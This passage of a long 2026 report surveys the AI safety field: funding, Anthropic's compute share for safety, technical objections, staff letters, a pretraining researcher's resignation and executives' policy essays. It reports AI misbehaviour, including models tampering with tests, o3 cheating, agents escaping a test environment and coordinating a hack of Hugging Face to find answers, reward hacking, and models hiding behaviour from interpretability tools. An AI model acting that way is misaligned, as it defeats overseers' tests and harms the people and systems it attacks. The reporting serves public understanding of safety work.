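Funding has grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The money pays for technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). A $10 million grant will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, a project few people of his standing would have publicly supported ten years ago.

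The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for public grant-making, lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Both sums are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and two funders have no figure for 2025. The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

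Funding totals are uncertain even for completed years. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is $324 million based on its main AI fund in the public database, $351 million by its own statement, and $409 million in Manifund's table, which adds a second fund for catastrophic risks.

A narrower definition reduces these sums considerably. Three of the grants that Coefficient Giving describes clearly go to technical alignment work: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and the $10 million for Tsimerman. Together they come to about $240 million, roughly a quarter of the year's expected total. Smaller grants would add to that, but spreading the Redwood grant over its two years would reduce it. The $240 million excludes a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, because that work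 is not alignment research, though it may well be useful to alignment researchers.

Government research programmes look small next to this. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control and robustness. These sums leave out what governments spend on their own testing institutes, so they understate total public spending on safety.

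*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which calls for safety research to keep pace with capabilities, reports that revenues from frontier models rose more than fivefold in a year and that investment in AI in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. By comparison, philanthropic funding for safety roughly tripled, from a tiny base, and the number of technical safety staff has grown by only about a fifth each year. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

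### Safety against capabilities at one company

Computing power is the best basis for comparing safety spending with capability spending, because a company's safety and capability researchers draw on the same supply. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies measure three things, including how they divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

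Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that serves customers. If half, $5 billion, went to research and development, safety would have received 6% of it, or $300 million, and other research $4.7 billion. At that rate, this one company would spend $1.2 billion a year on safety, about two thirds of what all 13 philanthropic funders expect to give, and almost $19 billion on other research. These amounts depend on the assumed half, but the 1 to 16 ratio of safety to other research does not.

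It does depend on what Anthropic calls safety. Training on human feedback shows why. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method makes a model less likely to help with a crime, and it also makes the model more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Suppose that such training takes 10% or 20% of research computing, and that Anthropic's 6% leaves it out. Suppose also that a third of the 6% is alignment research in the strict sense, and the rest is security, misuse filters and testing. Then the possible ratios are:

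| What counts as safety | Safety | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only (a third of the 6%) | 2% | 98% | 1 to 49 |
| Anthropic's figure | 6% | 94% | 1 to 16 |
| The same, plus human-feedback training at 10% | 16% | 84% | 1 to 5 |
| The same, plus human-feedback training at 20% | 26% | 74% | 1 to 3 |

Only the second row is a reported figure. The others show that a company can move its ratio from 1:49 to about 1:3 without changing what any of its computers do. For the same reason, OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment could look generous or trivial.

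Which row is right depends on the question. An estimate of how safe a model is should count everything that makes it safer, including human-feedback training. The first two rows are better for judging how seriously a company takes alignment, because they leave out work it would do anyway to please customers. Even then, the 6% describes a single week, and a large training run in that week would have lowered it.

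Outsiders would also need to check such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors can separate capability work from other work. They think a basic version would leave too many loopholes, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, the error could be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

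*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can give safety research more computing power by taking it either from serving customers or from capability research. With the baseline settings, moving enough compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a less pessimistic starting estimate. Taking some from capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But the model has to assume how much a given amount of research improves safety, which many critics say the field cannot measure.

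### The technical objections

The oldest objection is that alignment researchers study systems that do not exist. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison has merit, because nobody can plan sensibly for a crowded Mars before knowing how people will live there, and in 2015 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. A year later, Amodei and colleagues in effect replied by publishing a list of problems that described failures researchers could already study in simple systems.

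Ng's comparison is obsolete now that models tamper with the tests they are given. Coefficient Giving also mentions an independent investigation into OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The wider public was slower to take the risk seriously. Newton (2026), a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes in the column *The AI safety vibe shift* that the mainstream had until recently "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy".

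The objection still applies, but only to systems far more capable than people in every field, which do not yet exist and which worry alignment researchers most. Researchers try to get round this with "model organisms", named after the laboratory species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study. They deliberately create a misaligned model in a controlled setting, then test whether their methods can detect and correct the fault. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, told Transformer that these models provide "a testing ground for iteration". But a fault that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

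The lack of measurable progress is a harder objection to answer. Capability researchers can point to higher test scores, but alignment researchers have to show that a model will not do something, even in situations nobody has tested. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. The most popular research directions were interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do). Berg and colleagues suspect these are popular because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. Their company promotes neglected approaches, so they have an interest in this explanation.

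Recent models have partly weakened this objection, because researchers can now measure visible misbehaviour quite well, as METR did when it counted how often o3 cheated. They have also strengthened it, because a good result means less if a model can recognise that it is in a test or hide what it is doing. In a 2026 poll by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion, 84% of respondents on an online forum expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split. Both groups were self-selected or hand-picked, and the panel leaned towards people interested in animal welfare, so the poll is weak evidence of what the field thinks. It does show that confidence in interpretability, one of the field's most popular methods, is far from universal.

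Other critics accept that the problem is real, but expect ordinary engineering to deal with it, as companies find faults, hear complaints from customers and improve the next version. Their best example is human-feedback training, which turned raw language models into products that mostly do what people ask. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight have also worked better than he expected. But reward hacking has persisted even though it annoys customers.

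The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible, but that companies will not build it without regulation. According to Transformer, Russell says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. That number depends on the initial estimate of the risk. Someone who would accept a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster would need a millionfold improvement if they put the initial chance at 10%, but only a thousandfold improvement if they put it at one in ten thousand. Much of the argument about ordinary engineering is therefore about how dangerous AI is to begin with.

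The newest objection is that alignment is nearly solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left a safety job for this reason, argues that developers can keep learning from their failures as long as no new model suddenly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Garriga-Alonso thinks none will, because new models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend.

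The usual reply is that this trend is weak evidence about what happens once models surpass people. Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are far beyond human ability. One reason, according to Dario Amodei, is that a system more powerful than people has many more actions open to it, including ways of hiding what it does. Greenblatt also thinks that the risk depends heavily on effort, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7%. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks good if its current approaches can solve the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond them.

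Recent models support the optimists' claim that alignment has been easier so far than many researchers feared in the 2010s, but they do not show that it is nearly solved. Models are already doing mathematics that the best human experts could not, and the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened in 2026. If Ng's objection and the claim that alignment is nearly solved were both right, alignment research would have been worth doing for only a few years.

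### How the field formed and who belongs to it

Sociologists have also studied how the field came to believe what it does. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace the field to communities around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of existential risk. They examined four places where these communities meet: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and moral convictions become hard to separate from claims of fact.

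Much of what is known about the field's size and opinions comes from people inside it or paid by it. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot paid for the count of conference papers at the start of this section and supported CaML's poll. It also makes grants, including to people who want to move into safety careers, and Coefficient Giving has handed BlueDot one of its own programmes for this purpose. The numbers may still be right, and anyone can check the paper count using its public code and data, but few people outside the field have produced rival figures.

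The survey by Berg and colleagues suggests that the community was narrow and less united than its members thought. Most respondents were under 30, 84% were men, and only four called themselves conservative. They predicted that their colleagues would expect AGI within five years and would see alignment and capability research as incompatible, but most of their colleagues disagreed on both points. The sample came almost entirely from one online forum, so the results may describe that forum's regulars better than alignment researchers in general.

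By late 2026 the community had also begun to split. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter break between Anthropic, now a public company worth $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it.

In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the field should be broader. They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of practical safety work on current systems, much of it continuing older traditions of safety engineering. They say that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude the people who do this work, mislead the public about what the field covers, and lead those who doubt the extreme scenarios to resist safety measures.

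The conference data support their first point, since most authors of safety papers now have no visible tie to the community that Ahmed and colleagues described. A definition that required belief in existential risk would probably exclude many of them. But a broad field can grow quickly while work on losing control of very capable systems barely grows. The data include 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming, exactly twice as many as on oversight, monitoring, deception and control combined.

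## What engineers inside the leading companies say

Surveys of AI researchers mostly miss the people who train frontier models, so evidence of what they think comes from the letters they sign, the messages they post and the reasons they give for quitting. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development, and safety researchers at Anthropic wrote under their own names that AI could kill everyone. Far fewer have publicly called for a halt, and only a handful have resigned.

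### Warnings before 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A year later Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month amid disputes over the priority of safety, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Around the same time OpenAI dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

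That letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", came out in June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, as The Hill reported. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, lists the four promises they wanted from companies:

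- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- freedom to raise risks with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Open criticism has become easier since then, at least at Anthropic, where current employees publicly backed a departing colleague in September 2026. The fourth promise is harder to judge because the 2026 warnings contained very little confidential information.

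Reports of "safety resignations" often mix different complaints. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* covers two departures from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with deep reservations about its strategy. She wrote that advertising based on people's private conversations with a chatbot could manipulate them, an objection that may be right but is not evidence about alignment.

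### The July 2026 letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, with far more signatures and much milder wording than the 2024 letter. OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which two of its models escaped a closed test environment and searched for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

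Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, they argue, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need the option to buy time. But they say competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools for slowing down together. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They do not mention extinction, set a threshold for slowing down, or ask any company to change what it is doing now.

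The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list saved that evening, lists 867 by name and 267 anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the rest worked at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nobody from xAI had signed when Mowshowitz looked, but two days later *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026) listed xAI among the signatories' employers. By early August the total was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

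Press reports in September of a petition by more than 1,000 AI workers referred to this same document. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes the last eight words of the request and names Amodei as a signatory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives the number as more than 1,100, but also dates the petition to July and uses the phrase "deliberately pace". The totals probably differ because reporters took them from different days.

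OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signatories were therefore agreeing with their employers in public. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, although the letter did not criticise anyone. It took more nerve to sign a letter earlier in 2026, in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

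The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures that evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the count:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. The Google signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the share for DeepMind alone is probably below 1.9%. Not all the signatories were engineers; the list includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer.

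### What the signatories meant

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and their views varied widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the attempt to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

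Some of the commenters build the base models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Joseph doesn't know where this will stop, and thinks it prudent to be able to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is more worried, and is "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Pretraining staff work mainly on making models more capable, so these comments are evidence against the common assumption outside the companies that only the safety teams are worried.

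A high estimate of the risk does not always lead to a demand for drastic action. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, but endorses the letter as written. Thomas would use the extra time for better interpretability, independent audits and stronger methods of control, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a mild slowdown in mind, and says that most of the signatories he knows want a temporary one that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

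Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says its wording is deliberately ambiguous, so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that a reader could take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity. The vague wording brought in more signatures, but it also made it harder to tell what each signatory believes.

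### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" (*Who is Jacob Coxon*, 2026). Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). NDTV reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI.

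Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", a passage the Associated Press also quoted (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't expect anyone else to behave responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose careful phrases for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are, but outsiders can't check this.

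His interviews were more measured. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that competitive pressure might later lead a company to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. In an interview with WIRED, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said it was not cutting corners now (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He does not think current models threaten civilisation.

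Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility is therefore about running the race at all. He did not allege that Anthropic had broken a rule or hidden a result. Leike made a more specific complaint in 2024, that OpenAI's safety practices had got worse. Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe. His thread discloses little, but it is useful as testimony about his colleagues' beliefs because they could confirm or deny it.

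He wanted more than was proposed in the letter he had signed. In the thread he wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the WIRED interview he suggested a smaller first step, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on limits to recursive self-improvement and that wider international agreements might follow. He also urged researchers who stayed in their jobs to call for different conditions.

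### How colleagues replied

Several Anthropic researchers confirmed what Coxon had said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger said in a further comment, which NDTV also quotes, that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

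Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarises Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "this decade", which shortens the period by about six years. Nolan compares the estimate with the median of 10% for a loss of control in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. That question had no time limit and also counted severe disempowerment, so Hubinger is a good deal more pessimistic than the matching numbers suggest. The estimate is Hubinger's own, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly points out that it is neither a measurement nor a company forecast.

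Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to Lichtenberg, Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower capability gains.

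Cal Newport, a computer scientist outside the industry, read these posts differently. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger is really talking about one kind of system, an agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safeguards. He says companies could stop developing such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue, and he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. Hubinger's comment about present models shows that he fears systems that don't exist yet, so Newport has the wrong danger in mind. Newport does disagree with him about whether those systems will exist, much as researchers in the surveys disagree with one another. But if the people at Anthropic are right about the danger, Newport's question of why they continue becomes more pressing.

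More than 100 million people saw Coxon's announcement within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg warns against treating this reach as evidence. The public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are better evidence, because all three work at the company and had no obvious reason to agree with a departing critic.

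### What signatures and resignations can prove

If Coxon had resigned two months later, he would have owned shares in a company about to go public. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could also lose money if his warning hurt the whole industry. The value of the shares he gave up is not public. Giving them up is good evidence that he means what he says, but he could still be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

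Signing the July letter was much easier, because the companies supported it. For an Anthropic employee, whose chief executive had signed, it may even have been the comfortable choice. Unlike a survey, the letter also could not record disagreement, so employees who thought the danger was exaggerated can't be distinguished from those who were on holiday or never opened the email. If every signatory meant it, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff supported the request on the first evening, but the true share could be 15% or 90%. Anthropic's higher rate also does not prove that its staff are three times as concerned as OpenAI's, because the organisers may have had better contacts at Anthropic.

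People who leave are also a self-selected group, and those who stay have careers and shares to protect. An engineer with a large unvested stake has reason not to say that the company should stop, and perhaps not to think hard about whether it should. There can also be pressure not to voice doubts about the risk. Anthropic hires people who care about AI risk, so an employee who thought it was negligible might keep quiet. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, so when they describe what "we" or "AI developers" believe, they may be thinking mostly of people like themselves. Coxon worked in pretraining and reported the same beliefs, which is some evidence that they extend beyond safety teams.

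Even worried employees may not want their company to stop. Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs, and Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Most who give a reason say that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. Geoffrey Irving, who runs the alignment organisation Resolution, disagrees. He argues that the situation is now too dangerous for anyone at a frontier company to be doing capability research, and that one person or company stopping would make it easier for others to follow, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The July letter doesn't show how many of its signatories agree with him, because people on both sides could support its request.

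A representative survey could show what staff at each company think. An outside body would draw a random sample at each company, guarantee anonymity and publish the response rate. If 400 randomly chosen OpenAI employees all answered, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the view of the whole staff. The 1,324 people who signed the letter chose to do so, so their views may differ from those of the whole staff. With enough replies, the survey could compare pretraining staff with safety staff, and employees with large shareholdings with those who have small ones. It could also test Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, and Coxon's claim that OpenAI's staff take the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's.

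The most useful questions would be about action, such as whether employees would support a six-month halt to capability work if only their company stopped, and whether they would support it if every rival stopped too. If 15% said yes to the first question and 70% to the second, that would support the common explanation that worried people keep building because of competition. If only 20% said yes to the second, most staff would want to continue even without a race, perhaps because of the benefits they expect from AI, their shares, or a belief that the danger is still some way off.

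## Open letters, op-eds and position papers, and what followed

The July 2026 staff letter belongs to a series of public appeals about AI that began in 2015. One of these letters brought in research money within days, and politicians later used ideas and phrases from others. Critics often say that such letters achieve nothing, and the record mostly supports them on release dates, since no company is known to have held back a model in response to a letter.

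### What an appeal asks of its signatories

Appeals about AI differ in what they require of signatories. In some, signatories only endorse a priority, such as more safety research. In others, they call on someone else to act, usually governments or the whole industry. Appeals that bind signatories are rarer, because signatories then have to change their own conduct, for instance by letting outside inspectors into their company.

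In a January 2015 open letter on beneficial AI, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for more research on making AI systems do what people want. Elon Musk, who signed the letter and co-founded OpenAI that December, gave the institute $10 million within days, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. The request was met, but it was easy to meet because it required only donors' money and did not require anyone to build less.

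In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it. The statement contained no promises, so Anthropic did not break one when it released a new model, Claude 2, six weeks later.

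In March 2023, another letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but very few of them ran a company that could train such a system. Musk came closest, having registered the company that became xAI about two weeks earlier. The company released its first model that November, but the model was weaker than GPT-4, so training it was arguably consistent with the letter.

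| Appeal | Request | Type | Who would bear the cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial AI, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Names a priority | Donors | About $7 million in grants by July |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Asks others to act | Companies ready to train such a model | No company announced a pause |
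| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Names a priority | Nobody in particular | Political leaders took it up; the signatories' companies kept releasing models |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Asks others to act | Frontier companies and their investors | No ban, though a US senator pushed for one |
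| OpenAI and Anthropic papers, June 2026 | Slow frontier development worldwide | Asks others to act | All frontier companies, if governments agreed | New flagship models within the same fortnight; no global agreement by December |

The three chief executives signed the statement that required no sacrifice from them. None of them signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, either of which would have made them give up a great deal if it had succeeded. They may have had better reasons for not signing. Altman said in April 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Amodei has since explained why he thought a pause premature. Still, their signatures on the other statement are weak evidence of how seriously they take alignment, because they had little to lose by signing.

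The superintelligence statement drew support from an unusually wide range of people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The statement may have made his position easier to defend, but the Hugging Face hack, which happened in between, is a more likely cause of his push.

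*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies themselves published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier development. In the same two weeks, both released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools to win more users, and filed confidential paperwork to go public. The papers asked everyone to slow down, so a company could publish one and launch a model a few days later without contradicting itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at third hand, Anthropic's reason for not going first, which was that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That may be true, but any company in a race could give the same reason for not pausing first.

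### Amodei's essays, from testing to pacing

Amodei published three essays on AI policy between June and November 2026, asking for more in each. The first, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks.

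He now thought the dangers clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He proposed rules modeled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to meet security standards and report safety incidents promptly. The rest of the essay discusses jobs and taxes, scientific progress, civil liberties and geopolitics.

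These rules would keep an unsafe model from the public, but they would not limit how fast a company could build the next one. Amodei wrote that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it was too early to impose them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, that same week.

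Three months later, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the models.

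The other reason was the Hugging Face hack. It caused little harm, but Amodei worried about what a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

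His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, a permanent place inside it. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors can't legally make every kind of agreement.
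3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could also publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easiest, common testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

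The evaluators bind Anthropic but do not slow it down. Amodei defends them as the step that makes later promises verifiable. This is reasonable, since a promise to go slower means little if nobody outside can check it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and Anthropic's evaluators had no such backing. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing.

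### Who agreed, and to what

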